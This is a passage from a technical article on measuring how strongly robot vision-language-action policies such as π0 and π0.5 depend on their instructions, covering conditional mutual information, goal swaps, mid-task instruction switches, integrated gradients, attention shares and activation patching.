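The score also isn't proportional to the adherence rate. The mixed policy follows a swapped goal 20% of the time but scores only about a tenth as much as the tracker when the goals are equally likely. A policy that picks either fruit with equal probability, whatever the goal, follows the goal half the time and scores zero.

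The formulas in the two training papers would give different numbers, because both Strouse and colleagues and Goyal and colleagues weight the goal-averaged policy by how often each goal occurs overall, P(g), rather than how often it occurs in the given situation, P(g|s). The results agree only where the situation gives no information about the goal. If green and white tables are equally common, their formula gives the tracker 1 bit at the training frequencies instead of 0.286, and the mixed policy 0.148 instead of 0.045. Their formula never gives less than the true value, because the average divergence from any other reference policy is at least as large as the average divergence from the true average.

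### When the situation gives the goal away

Uncertainty can't be negative, so H(G|S) − H(G|A,S) can't exceed its first term:

I(A;G|S) ≤ H(G|S).

An action can reveal at most what the observer doesn't already know about the goal. At the fruit table with training frequencies, this limit is 0.286 bits, and the tracker reaches it. If color and goal were perfectly paired, the limit would be zero, so the tracker and the cue follower would both score zero.

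In many robot datasets, the ceiling H(G|S) is close to zero. Fano's inequality bounds it using the error rate of a classifier that predicts the task from the scene. If the classifier is wrong in a fraction e of cases and there are K goals, H(G|S) is at most h(e) + e log₂(K − 1), where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. For the classifier that Chen and colleagues trained on RoboTwin 2.0, e is below 0.001 and K is 50, so the ceiling is at most about 0.017 bits. It would be 5.64 bits if the scene didn't distinguish the 50 goals. Even a policy that followed instructions perfectly would therefore score almost zero on that data.

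Lian and colleagues derive the same bound for robot datasets and conclude that it prevents a model from learning any dependence on the instruction beyond what the images already supply. That conclusion is too strong, because the bound limits only what the data can show about the policy. A network computes some action for "fetch the milk" in the ketchup scene even if the two never occurred together in training. The data from that scene don't determine that action, and an imitation loss computed on them cannot detect a policy that ignores its instruction. But the network may have learned what the words mean from other scenes.

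The measurement therefore depends on where the goals come from. The *observed* quantity uses the goals that occur with each situation in the data, with probabilities P(g|s). The *intervened* quantity uses goals that the experimenter assigns independently of the situation, for example with equal probability for every goal achievable from it. The two columns for the fruit table show one example of each. Only the intervened quantity can distinguish a policy that ignores its goal from one that uses its goal but is given only one goal per situation in the data.

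Goal-swap results can be used to roughly estimate the mutual information between goal and action. When Jiang and colleagues changed the object named in the instruction on LIBERO's Object suite, π0.5 approached the newly named object in 13.0% of trials. If we assume that the six objects in a scene are equally likely as goals, that π0.5 always approaches the old target when the instruction names it, and that it behaves the same way in every scene, the mutual information between the goal and the object it approaches is about 0.28 bits, out of a possible 2.58. GR00T N1.7 approached the new target in 1.3% of trials, which gives about 0.03 bits. Without goal swaps, the mutual information within each of these scenes is zero for both policies, because the layout identifies the task.

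A policy that grabs one of the six objects at random has a higher adherence rate than π0.5, but the mutual information between its goal and action is zero bits. π0.5 nearly always stays with the old target, but when it switches, it goes to the object the instruction names, which the adherence rate alone doesn't show.

An intervened score depends on which goals the experimenter includes. Dividing it by the entropy of the assigned goals gives a fraction that is easier to compare across tests, but the set must still contain only valid goals. A random sentence that disrupts the robot changes its actions, and this change counts as information about the goal. GR00T loses almost half its success when given random sentences, so including them could make it look quite sensitive to its instructions, even though it hardly ever follows a valid instruction swapped in for the original.

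The observed quantity also shrinks during an episode. When an arm is halfway to the banana, its position already reveals the goal, so even the tracker's next movement adds almost no information about the goal. Assigning the tracker a different goal at that moment would show that it still uses the one it is given.

### Training without the instruction

Besides the LIBERO runs, Lian and colleagues trained a policy with its instruction masked and tested it on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark. It succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of policy trained with instructions.

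They interpret the small gap as a sign that standard models can succeed without relying on language. But as on LIBERO, the gap describes the benchmark, not how much a trained policy depends on language. More than half the trials failed in both conditions, so most of the difficulty probably comes from something other than knowing the task.

The results differ for the masked policy that they trained on real robot recordings. It almost never succeeded in SimplerEnv, a set of simulated scenes that look quite different from the recordings, and they call this the key evidence for a visual shortcut. But the corresponding model trained with instructions averaged 55.2% on SimplerEnv. It should have failed too if it had collapsed into a vision-only policy, so the instructions seem to have taught it something.

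LangForce rewards the quantity that Goyal and colleagues penalize. It adds a term to the training objective based on log [π(a|s,g) / π(a|s)], whose average is the conditional mutual information between goal and action. Average success on SimplerEnv rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. Interventional measurements before and after training would be needed to show that the policy also became more dependent on its instruction.

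### How much information the task requires

A policy can score low because its task requires little information about the goal. For example, a corridor nine steps long might end at a junction with four doors, each equally likely to be the goal. In the corridor, the correct action is to step forward whatever the goal, so a perfect policy's actions reveal nothing about it. At the junction, they reveal 2 bits. The average over the ten steps is 0.2 bits, and no policy needs a higher average to reach the correct door every time. A policy that edged toward the left wall for two of the doors and toward the right wall for the other two would score about 1 bit at each corridor step, without reaching the correct door any more reliably.

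Van Dijk and colleagues mapped how much information about the goal an optimal agent needs in each cell of a six-room grid. The goal could be any open cell in a room, and the agent could move in four directions. The agent needed the most information in central cells, where the goal could lie in any direction, and especially at crossing points between doorways. It needed little in remote cells, where most goals lie in the same direction. It often needed less in a doorway than just beside it, because only two of the four moves are useful in a doorway.

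A raw score therefore needs a yardstick, and the natural one is the information that an optimal policy needs in the same situations with the same goals. The useful number is the ratio

I(A;G|S) of the policy / smallest I(A;G|S) of any optimal policy.

A ratio near zero means the policy ignores goal information the task requires. A ratio near one is consistent with correct use of the goal but doesn't prove it, because the contrary policy also has a ratio of one. A ratio above one means the policy varies its actions with the goal in ways the task doesn't require.

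The denominator must be the smallest value because several policies can be optimal. If the goal lies to the northeast, an agent can go north first or east first. An agent that always goes north first needs less goal information than one that picks its route according to the exact goal, yet arrives just as soon. Van Dijk (2013), in *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour*, also found that an agent can to some extent substitute information about its state for information about its goal without losing performance.

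The ratio does not directly measure success. In the six-room grid, an agent could earn close to 90% of the maximum reward with half the goal information that optimal behavior required. So a ratio of 0.5 could indicate a serious failure on one task and a mild inefficiency on another.

For small grids, an iterative algorithm finds the minimum mutual information needed. For robots, the best available substitute is probably the mutual information measured for an expert that can act on every goal, like the programmed expert that Guo and colleagues used to check their instructions. This value may be above the minimum, since the expert might vary its movements across goals more than it needs to.

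Many systems compress the goal G into a short code Z before it reaches the part that chooses actions, and this step sometimes loses information. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls the code action-sufficient if I(A;G|S,Z) = 0, where S is the state and A is the optimal action. This means that, given the state and the code, the full goal provides no further information about the optimal action.

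Their example is an agent on a number line that can step left or right, with a code that stores only the distance to the goal. A goal one step to the left and a goal one step to the right get the same code. The distance is enough to calculate how good the agent's position is, but not which way to go. If the two goals are equally likely, choosing correctly takes 1 bit of information, and the code contains none of it. Further training of the part that chooses actions would not recover it.

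### Distance to the goal

The information that recorded behavior contains about a goal also depends on how far away the goal is. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) study policies trained by hindsight relabeling, which takes an action at time t in a recording and treats the state reached k steps later as if it had been the goal. They prove that the mutual information between the action and the relabeled goal given the current state, I(A_t; S_{t+k} | S_t), never increases as k grows.

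The proof uses the fact that an action affects the distant future only through the nearer future, so any information about the action in the state 100 steps later must already be in the state 10 steps later. The information strictly decreases when different paths merge. For example, a robot can move three objects into place in six orders, all ending in the same arrangement. A goal taken just after the first object is in place identifies which object came first (1.58 bits if all three are equally likely), but the final arrangement contains no information about this.

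The result assumes that whoever produced the recordings chose each action based only on the current state. People with a destination in mind may not do this. Suppose someone heading for the kitchen always passes a pillar on the left, and someone heading for the study always passes it on the right. The two paths meet just beyond the pillar, where the person's position doesn't reveal which side they took. Ten steps later, the room they are in reveals it. For human demonstrations, the decay is therefore a plausible tendency but isn't guaranteed.

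Zhou and colleagues tested whether the decay affects trained policies. They varied how distant the training goals were, but at test time a planner always gave the policy subgoals at the same short distance, which should have removed any difficulty that came only from distant goals being harder to reach. Policies trained by imitation still became much worse at reaching these subgoals as their training goals became more distant. Policies trained by reinforcement learning, which also receive information about the goal through estimates of future reward, declined less. Mixing in unrelated states as training goals, which directly weakens the link between action and goal, lowered performance for every method.

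They also measured how strongly each policy's output responded to small changes in its inputs. The share of this response due to the goal fell as the training goals became more distant, even when the test goals were equally close. They note that this measure only indicates locally how much the action depends on the goal and is not an estimate of I(A;G|S).

A policy can score low on distant goals because the right action is the same for most of them, or because training on them has made the policy less responsive to goals in general. Averaging over all distances mixes these two causes. Scoring the policy on nearby goals, where the right action usually depends on the goal, helps separate them.

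## Changing the goal partway through a task

Swapping the goal at the start of an episode shows whether a policy uses its goal at that moment, but its reliance on the goal can change within a second or two. On LIBERO's Goal suite, the policy needs the instruction to choose its first movement. Once the arm has moved some way toward the wine bottle, its position becomes a new cue that correlates with the task, and the policy could finish without using the instruction again.

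Suppose the fruit table is now gray and the two goals are equally common, so only the instruction identifies the fruit. A policy called the committer uses the goal for the first few steps and then heads for whichever fruit its gripper is closer to. It takes the named fruit every time, and its adherence rate is 100% whenever the goal is swapped before the arm moves. But if a person says "apple" and then changes it to "banana" after the arm has started toward the apple, the tracker turns around, while the committer still delivers the apple.

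Li, Liu and colleagues ran this kind of test on the released LIBERO versions of π0 and π0.5 in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026). Each run begins under an old instruction, which the experimenters replace with a new one at a chosen step. A run counts as a success if the robot reaches the new task's goal first, as capture if it reaches the old task's goal first, and as freezing if it reaches neither before time runs out. Capture corresponds to persistence in an ordinary goal swap. Freezing includes robots that turn toward the new goal too late as well as those that stall. The policy's random noise depends only on the initial state and the step, so runs from the same state are essentially identical until the instruction changes.

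### The transmission ratio

Success is a late and indirect sign of whether a new instruction had any effect, because the robot also has to carry out the new task. Li and colleagues therefore also measure the immediate change in the policy's planned movement. At a state s, let Δ(s) be the difference that replacing the old goal g with the new goal g′ makes to the policy's average movement:

Δ(s) = E[a | s, g′] − E[a | s, g].

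Let d*(s) be the change that the new goal requires. It is the average movement in successful runs of the new task from similar states, minus the policy's average movement under the old goal. The transmission ratio is

ρ(s) = ⟨Δ(s), d*(s)⟩ / ‖d*(s)‖²,

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the dot product and ‖d*(s)‖² is the squared length of the required change. A ratio of 1 means that the policy makes the whole required change, and 0 means that it makes none of it.

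For example, suppose a gripper moves in two dimensions and the new goal requires a change of (4, 0), but the policy's movement changes by (1, 3). The dot product is 4 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 4 and the squared length is 16, so the ratio is 0.25. The actual change has a length of √10, or about 3.2, which is 79% of the required length. An experimenter who measured only the size of the change would conclude that the policy responded almost fully, although most of its response was at right angles to the required direction. Other responses to the same required change show the difference more sharply:

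| Actual change | Length relative to required change | Transmission ratio |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 1.00 | 1 |
| (1, 3) | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| (0, 4) | 1.00 | 0 |
| (−4, 0) | 1.00 | −1 |

The ratio ignores sideways movement, so a change of (4, 30) would also score 1. Because it uses averages, it gives 0.5 both to a policy that turns fully toward the new object half the time and to one that always aims midway between the two objects and reaches neither. It also assumes that the policy was following the old goal. When the contrary policy is told "apple", it is already heading for the banana, so a switch to "banana" requires no change and the ratio is undefined.

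### Two identical bowls

The main experiment uses two tasks from LIBERO's Spatial suite that share one layout, with one black bowl on the stove and an identical one on a wooden cabinet. At the start, the tasks differ only in which bowl the instruction tells the robot to put on the plate. Without a switch, π0 completed 115 of 120 runs and π0.5 completed all 120. The table shows how many of 20 switches succeeded in each direction.

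| Step of the switch | π0, stove to cabinet | π0, cabinet to stove | π0.5, stove to cabinet | π0.5, cabinet to stove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 16 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| 10 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Switching the goal at the start succeeded in 80 of 80 trials, while switching it 15 steps later succeeded in 2 of 80. Switches after that, up to step 80, almost never worked.

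The horizon is the step after which switches fail. Li and colleagues define it in two ways: as the first step at which the transmission ratio falls to a chosen threshold, and as the first switch step at which the success rate is at most half its value at step 0. Their results use the second definition, which puts the horizon at step 10 in all four columns. They tested switches only every five steps, so the true horizon could be a little earlier.

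The gripper typically closed on the bowl 30 to 40 steps after the horizon, so the robot was still moving through free space with an empty gripper when it stopped following new instructions. It would not have had to put anything down to turn to the other bowl.

A lack of skill could still explain some failures. Both policies can fetch either bowl from the starting position, but the demonstrations never show an arm that starts toward the stove and ends at the cabinet. Capture is hard to explain this way, because the robot smoothly completes the old task. In 160 trials with switches between steps 12 and 42, π0.5 was captured in 71.9% and froze in 26.9%. π0 was captured in 49.4% and froze in the rest, mostly when the goal switched from the cabinet to the stove. When a policy froze, it may have ignored the new instruction, or it may have responded to it but been unable to reach the bowl.

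### A new object or a new destination

On the Goal suite, Li and colleagues tested eight switches between tasks, with eight trials of each switch at each step. Six redirect the robot to a different object, such as from the wine bottle to the cream cheese. The other two keep the same bowl but change its destination from the stove to the plate or the reverse. π0.5 gave these results:

| Step of the switch | Different object | Same bowl, new destination |
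|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 of 48 | 16 of 16 |
| 20 | 12 of 48 | 16 of 16 |
| 40 | 7 of 48 | 16 of 16 |
| 60 | 1 of 48 | 14 of 16 |

When the goal changed at step 0, π0.5 succeeded in all 64 trials across the eight switches. From step 20 on, it seldom switched to a new object, but it followed every change of destination up to step 40. Destination switches began to fail in large numbers only at step 80, when the arm was already carrying the bowl toward the old destination. π0 showed the same contrast at step 20, succeeding in 2 of 48 object switches and 16 of 16 destination switches.

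When a robot arm is moving toward a bowl, its position shows which object it will pick up but not where it will put it. At that stage, π0.5 still uses the part of the instruction that the arm's position doesn't show, the destination. A single figure for how much a policy depends on its goal can therefore mislead even at one moment in one run, because the policy may be using the destination while ignoring the object.

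The object switches failed differently from the bowl switches. When the instruction changed at step 20, π0.5 completed the old task in only 2.1% of trials and froze in 72.9%. When it changed at step 40, π0.5 completed the old task in 20.8%. These runs show that the new instruction failed to produce the new behavior, but they give less evidence about whether the robot was still pursuing the old goal.

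The Object suite shows both kinds of failure. When Li and colleagues switched π0.5's goal from the alphabet soup to the salad dressing, it succeeded in 10 of 10 trials at step 0, 7 of 10 at step 8 and 1 of 10 at step 16. In seven of the step-16 trials, the robot put the soup in the basket. The reverse switch succeeded in only 1 of 10 trials even at step 0. A switch at step 0 is an ordinary goal swap, and this result fits the low adherence that Jiang and colleagues measured on the same suite.

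### What the imitation loss cannot distinguish

Li and colleagues trace these failures to the training data with a proof about policies that learn by imitation. The proof assumes that each demonstration follows one instruction from beginning to end. Some states s are *committed*, meaning that every demonstration passing through s had the same instruction, g*(s). The state includes the camera images and the arm's recent motion, so an arm well on its way to the stove bowl would be in a committed state if only stove-bowl demonstrations pass through that state.

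The next premise is that training minimizes an average loss over the demonstrations,

J(π) = E[ℓ(π(·|s,g), a)],

where ℓ measures how badly the policy's output matches the demonstrated action a.

Now take any policy π and build a "deafened" version of it, π̃. In committed states, π̃ discards the instruction it receives and acts as π would under g*(s). In all other states, it acts exactly as π does. The two policies can differ only when a committed state occurs with an instruction other than g*(s), and by definition no demonstration contains such a pair. They therefore give the same output on every training example, and

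J(π̃) = J(π).

Switching the goal in a committed state has no effect on π̃, so its transmission ratio is 0 wherever the new goal requires a change in behavior.

At the gray table, the tracker and the committer are such a pair. They differ only when the instruction is "banana" and the arm is well on its way to the apple, which never happens in training. They would have the same success rate in ordinary episodes. More demonstrations of the same kind would not separate them, because they would add no new combinations of instruction and state. Demonstrations that pass through the same states under different instructions would separate them.

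The result shows that policies that use the instruction and policies that ignore it do equally well in training, so it doesn't prove that a trained policy must ignore it. Which kind training produces depends on the network, its earlier training and the learning algorithm. Li and colleagues also assume that networks tend to adopt the simplest sufficient cue, and they count ignoring a redundant input as the simplest solution. The assumption about simple cues is plausible and other work on shortcut learning supports it, but it isn't part of what the proof establishes. As with scenes that reveal the goal from the start, a network may have learned elsewhere what the instruction means.

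The tie is also exact only if the state identifies the instruction with certainty. If even one demonstration in a thousand took the arm through the same state under another instruction, a policy that uses the instruction would have a slightly lower loss than one that ignores it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is less sharp in real data but do not quantify this.

### When the state reveals the task

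If committed states cause the failures, the horizon should fall at the point where the task can be read from the state alone. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to name the task from the policy's internal image features, which they computed with an empty instruction. They used runs without a switch, tested the classifier on held-out runs and repeated the test at successive steps. For the two bowls:

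| Step | Classifier accuracy (π0, π0.5) | Transmission ratio (π0, π0.5) | Successful switches, both policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Chance (50%) | 0.89, 0.93 | 80 of 80 |
| 10 | 96%, 100% | 0.59, 0.42 | 29 of 80 |
| 20 | Above 93% for both | 0.41, 0.01 | At most 1 of 80 |

The task became readable by step 10, the horizon, and the transmission ratio fell over the same steps. This gives the explanation limited support, because the evidence comes from one pair of tasks. Readability, distance traveled and elapsed time also all increase together, so the experiment can't show which of them matters. On the Goal suite, the classifier reached 69% for π0 and 84% for π0.5 (chance is 10%) at step 20, when most object switches already failed. Some of those tasks differ only in where the same object goes, so a classifier that recognized the object perfectly would still confuse them. The contrast between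 object and destination switches is better evidence, because it compares switches at the same step that differ in whether the robot's position has revealed the answer.

The transmission ratio also doesn't track success closely. At step 10, π0 had the higher ratio but followed 11 of 40 switches, against 18 of 40 for π0.5. Through the approach and the grasp, π0's ratio stayed between 0.36 and 0.49, although its switches almost always failed. So π0 was not deaf in the sense of the proof. It shifted its movement toward the new target, but not far enough to reach it. π0.5's ratio recovered from 0.01 at step 20 to 0.45 at step 60, but its success rate did not recover. The ratio rose even though the task remained easy to read from the images, which the proposition does not explain.

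The instruction's loss of influence does not show up in the attention weights, which set how strongly each part of the input feeds into a computation. At step 30, the part of π0.5 that computes actions still gave the instruction 92% as much attention as at the start, but the transmission ratio was 0.13. In one run that Li and colleagues examined closely, "cabinet" still received the most attention of any word in the new instruction at step 30. Yet all 16 movements they sampled under the new instruction led to the bowl on the stove, as did all 16 under the old one. They conclude that the policy still processes the instruction but no longer acts on it. Attention weights can show that the instruction was available when the action was computed, but not that it affected the action.

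### Other measurements of switching

*DERAIL* (2026) covers more policies and tasks. The team tested five policies on all 90 ordered pairs of the Goal suite's ten tasks, with one trial per pair at each step, always from the same initial state. At the switch, they discarded any movements the policy had already planned under the old instruction. The table gives the share of switches that succeeded.

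| Policy | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1% | 22.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| π0 | 72.2% | 32.2% | 30.0% | 13.3% |
| π0.5 | 90.0% | 73.3% | 52.2% | 34.4% |
| FastWAM | 82.2% | 56.7% | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 94.4% | 82.2% | 67.8% | 58.9% |

Every policy followed fewer switches when the switch came later, but for most the decline was more gradual than in the experiment with the bowls. π0.5 still followed 17.8% of switches at step 60. Averaging probably smooths the curve, because each pair of tasks can have its own sharp horizon, depending on how soon the two paths separate. If π0.5 completes nearly all tasks without a switch, its horizon on these 90 pairs, defined as the point where success falls to half its starting rate, would be around step 25 instead of step 10. A horizon in steps therefore depends on the tasks as well as the policy.

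The 52.2% for π0.5 at step 20 is about twice the 25% that Li and colleagues found for switches to a different object. The 90 pairs include some that change only the destination, which raises the average, and the six object switches may have been harder than most. Success among those six ranged from none of eight trials (cream cheese to wine bottle) to four of eight (the reverse).

LingBot-VA kept the most responsiveness, but it almost never followed Jiang and colleagues' swaps on the Object suite, probably because the cue is present from the start in that suite. On the Goal suite, the cue appears only as the run proceeds.

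A second experiment in *DERAIL* separates the effect of the robot's position from that of its history. In CALVIN, another simulator of tabletop manipulation, the team placed the arm partway along the path to one object and gave the policy only the instruction for a different one, so it had no earlier instruction or actions to continue. π0.5 succeeded in only 23.3% of trials when the arm started 9 to 15 steps along the path to the first object, and in 0.8% at 21 to 27 steps. The arm's position was therefore enough to cause the failure. The team had trained the policies on objects that stayed near fixed places. When they trained and tested with objects scattered over the table, and with twice as many demonstrations, π0.5's success rates rose to 44.6% and 6.3%. Training conditions evidently affect how strongly the arm's position influences the policy, though this comparison can't separate the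 effect of the scattering from that of the extra data.

In a version of the CALVIN test where the policies received the old instruction first, the robot completed some task other than the new one in 17.0% of π0's failures, 14.6% of π0.5's and 1.3% of FastWAM's. As on the Goal suite, most failed switches were not clear cases of pursuing the old goal.

The same team also tested an instruction that should require no skill, "remain still". They trained OpenVLA-OFT on 100 additional short recordings in which the arm did not move under this instruction. They then let the policy begin each of the ten Goal tasks and switched the instruction to "remain still" after 5 to 25 steps. In all 50 runs, the gripper ended more than 10 cm from its position at the switch, and the average distance was 23 cm after 100 steps. The result weakens the objection that policies fail only because the new movement is unfamiliar.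 But no run began with "remain still", so the test can't rule out that the policy may not have learned what the instruction means from so few recordings.

Measurements of π0.5's internal activations in *DERAIL* agree with the attention result. The team gave the policy four instructions at the same state and measured how far apart the activations were. Between steps 10 and 25 of a run toward the wine bottle, the separation fell by 5 to 10% in the part that processes language and images, and by 81 to 84% in the part that generates movements. The instruction's influence seems to disappear late in the computation, though the team examined only a handful of states this way.

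Two earlier studies also found the collapse. *SwitchVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) timed switches by contact with the object instead of by step count. On the Goal suite, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT followed about 41% of switches made before contact and 8 to 13% of those made during or after it, compared with success rates of 92% and 98% without a switch. The criterion was stricter because dropping a held object counted as a failure, so the figures for switches during or after contact partly measure how well a robot can undo what it has begun.

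In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy could complete every other task in the Goal suite from states sampled along a run. The average success rate was 25.2% for OpenVLA-OFT, 29.5% for MolmoAct, another VLA, and 40.3% for π0.5, although each completed over 90% of ordinary episodes. With ten tasks and ten repetitions, testing one step per task takes 900 runs. To find the states where switches are likely to fail without doing all these runs, they estimate the conditional mutual information between action and instruction, which they report correlates strongly with success after a switch. This takes much less compute than running every switch to the end, but unlike the transmission ratio, it doesn't measure the direction of the change.

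## Attributing actions to the goal input

In a goal swap, the experimenter changes the instruction and observes what the robot does, without looking inside the policy. Attribution instead examines a single decision and scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The parts are usually tokens, the pieces into which a network divides its input, such as a word of the instruction or a patch of a camera image. Attribution is easy to run because the robot doesn't have to carry out the task, and some versions also show where in the network the goal takes effect.

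### Gradients and integrated gradients

Let F(s,g) be one number that the policy computes, such as its probability of reaching for the apple. Networks represent each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, so the stated goal is a vector with entries g_i. The simplest attribution is the gradient,

∂F(s,g) / ∂g_i,

which answers the question of how fast the output would change if entry i changed very slightly. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust a network, gives the gradient for every entry at once.

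Replacing one instruction with another is not a small change, however. The embeddings of "milk" and "ketchup" are some distance apart, and the output can be flat around one and still differ at the other. Suppose the goal is a single number g and the output is f(g) = min(g, 1). At g = 2 the gradient is 0, so the goal seems to contribute nothing, yet changing g from 2 to 0 changes the output by 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the same function to argue that gradients fail a basic requirement that if two inputs differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature should get some of the credit. The problem is likely to arise when a policy is confident. A probability close to 100% can hardly rise further, so its gradient is close to zero for every input, including the one that made the policy confident.

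Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline g′ to the actual input g:

IG_i = (g_i − g′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(g′ + α(g − g′)) / ∂g_i] dα.

Integrated gradients measures how much entry i of the goal contributed to the difference between the output at the actual input, F(g), and the output at the baseline, F(g′). For min(g, 1) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line between them and 0 over the second half. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the full change of 1. The attributions of all the entries add up to F(g) − F(g′), a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral.

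The result depends on the baseline. In the same example, a baseline of 0.5 gives the goal an attribution of 0.5, a baseline of 1 gives 0, and a baseline of −1 gives 2.

### What a neutral goal would be

Sundararajan and colleagues use the baseline to represent the absence of a cause. They suggest a black image for image networks and an all-zero embedding for text, and recommend a baseline at which the network's output is close to zero. Two years later, *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) still described the choice of baseline as an open research question.

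Choosing a baseline is harder for goals than for images. A black image contains no objects, so a classifier can reasonably give every label a low score, but a policy has to do something even without a goal. Suppose a tracker takes the apple when it receives no instruction. With an empty instruction as the baseline, the instruction "apple" gets an attribution of zero because it doesn't change the output, even though the tracker would take the banana if asked. The opposite error occurs with π0. Its success collapsed without instructions, so an empty baseline would give the instruction a large attribution, even though naming a new object seldom redirected the policy.

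A better baseline is another valid goal, g′, in the same situation. By completeness, the attributions then add up to F(s,g) − F(s,g′), the effect of a goal swap on that output. Two ordinary runs of the network give the same total, so integrated gradients add only a division of the effect among the words. That division is only as trustworthy as the network's behavior at the points along the line between the two goals, and most of those points are blends of two instructions that no person would write.

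The situation has to stay fixed along the line as well. Suppose a policy reaches for the apple if the table is green, if the instruction says "apple", or both. Let c be 1 for a green table and g be 1 for "apple", and let the output be

F(c,g) = c + g − cg.

With a baseline of c = 0 and g = 0, integrated gradients give the color and the instruction half the credit each. But on a green table this policy takes the apple whatever the instruction says. Keeping c at 1 and moving only g gives the instruction an attribution of zero, which correctly shows that the goal doesn't matter in that situation. The half share instead reflects a way of dividing credit between two causes when either would have been enough. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which their method and a rival one divide the credit differently, and say that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective.

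### Attention shares

VLAs are built largely from attention layers, in which each token collects information from other tokens in amounts set by the attention weights. These weights can look like a measure of how much each token matters. *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran* (2026), a study of how detailed an instruction should be, uses the weights from action tokens as evidence of whether a model relies more on vision or language.

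A raw weight ignores the size of what the receiving token collects. A large weight on a tiny vector contributes very little. Jiang and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the vector it applies to. For action token i and source token j, they compute

e_ij = Σ A_ij v_j W and share_ij = ‖e_ij‖ / Σ_k ‖e_ik‖,

where A_ij is the attention weight, v_j is the vector that the source supplies, W is the matrix that converts it into the form the receiving token uses, and the first sum runs over all layers and all parallel attention units. Summing the shares over the instruction's tokens answers the question of how much of what the action tokens collect comes from the instruction.

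On LIBERO, the instruction's share was 25.6% to 27.9% for π0.5 and 18.5% to 23.4% for GR00T N1.7. On RoboTwin 2.0 it was about 1.7% and 12%, and on physical robots 9.7% and 13.5%. The next table lists these shares with the proportion of its normal success that each policy lost when a random sentence replaced the instruction. The RoboTwin figures come from its "clean" version, which doesn't randomize the scenes.

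| Setting | π0.5: instruction's share | π0.5: success lost | GR00T: instruction's share | GR00T: success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Long | 25.6–27.9% | 14.9% | 18.5–23.4% | 36.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 25.6–27.9% | 33.9% | 18.5–23.4% | 46.4% |
| LIBERO Goal | 25.6–27.9% | 88.1% | 18.5–23.4% | 95.9% |
| RoboTwin, clean | about 1.7% | 32.9% | about 12% | 30.4% |

For π0.5, the attention share is about fifteen times smaller on RoboTwin than on LIBERO's Object suite, but replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowers its success rate by a third on both. Within LIBERO, the share hardly varies, while the loss in success ranges from 15% to 88%. The attention share therefore doesn't predict how much a policy's performance depends on receiving a sensible instruction.

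The comparison doesn't show that π0.5 uses its goal equally on the two benchmarks, because part of each drop may come from disruption alone. It also doesn't show that the share is miscalculated, because a share is relative and falls when the camera images contribute more, even if the instruction contributes as much as before.

The share also can't measure dependence on the goal, for two reasons. First, some of an instruction's words are the same for every task. Much of the instruction's quarter share on the Object suite may come from "pick up the" and "place it in the basket", which can't influence the choice of object. Second, the goal can reach the action through tokens outside the instruction. In π0.5, image tokens collect information from the instruction before the action tokens collect from them, and the calculation credits the images with everything their tokens pass on, including what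 came from the instruction.

Jiang and colleagues present their attention results as descriptive and state that the results don't establish a causal role. In one example, they changed the target from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the new target's name stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot then grasped. Attention matched behavior in that example, but not in the runs where π0.5 kept attending to an instruction it no longer followed.

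### Activation patching

Activation patching changes something inside the network and observes the result. The experimenter first runs the policy on a clean input and on a corrupted one, for example the same scene with two different instructions, and stores the activations. A third run repeats the corrupted input, except that at one chosen place the experimenter substitutes the activation from the clean run. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, write the effect at layer ℓ as

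AcP(ℓ) = M(a_ℓ ← a_ℓ^clean) − M(a_ℓ^corrupt),

where M is a number that scores the output. The method answers the question of whether the activation at that place carries information that changes the output. Replacing every activation that depends on the instruction would amount to a goal swap, so patching in effect divides a goal swap into parts.

The choice of M determines what the result means. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) uses a score with a direction. The team ran π0.5 and two other VLAs, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, on scenes with two objects, such as an apple on the left and a banana on the right. They compared three planned paths of the arm: the original path τ_o, the path after patching τ_patch, and the path τ_ref that the policy plans in the same scene when the instruction names the other object. The score is

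E = ⟨τ_patch − τ_o, τ_ref − τ_o⟩ / ‖τ_ref − τ_o‖².

It is 0 if the patch doesn't move the path toward the reference and 1 if it moves it all the way.

The team patched the connections that carry information from the part of the network that processes images and text to the action expert, which generates movements. In MolmoBot, one of the 36 connections accounted for over half of the shift, and three adjacent connections accounted for close to 70%. Three adjacent connections accounted for over 70% in π0.5 and over 40% in MolmoAct2. Most of the other connections had little effect.

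To find out what passes through these connections, the team varied how the two runs differed. An activation might carry the name of the requested object, the layout of the scene, or the place where the arm should go, and each possibility predicts a different pattern:

| What the patched activation carries | Runs request different objects in the same place | Runs request different objects in different places | Runs request the same object in different places |
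|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the object | Arm changes target | Arm changes target | No change |
| Layout of the scene | Arm changes target | No change | Arm changes target |
| Place to go | No change | Arm changes target | Arm changes target |

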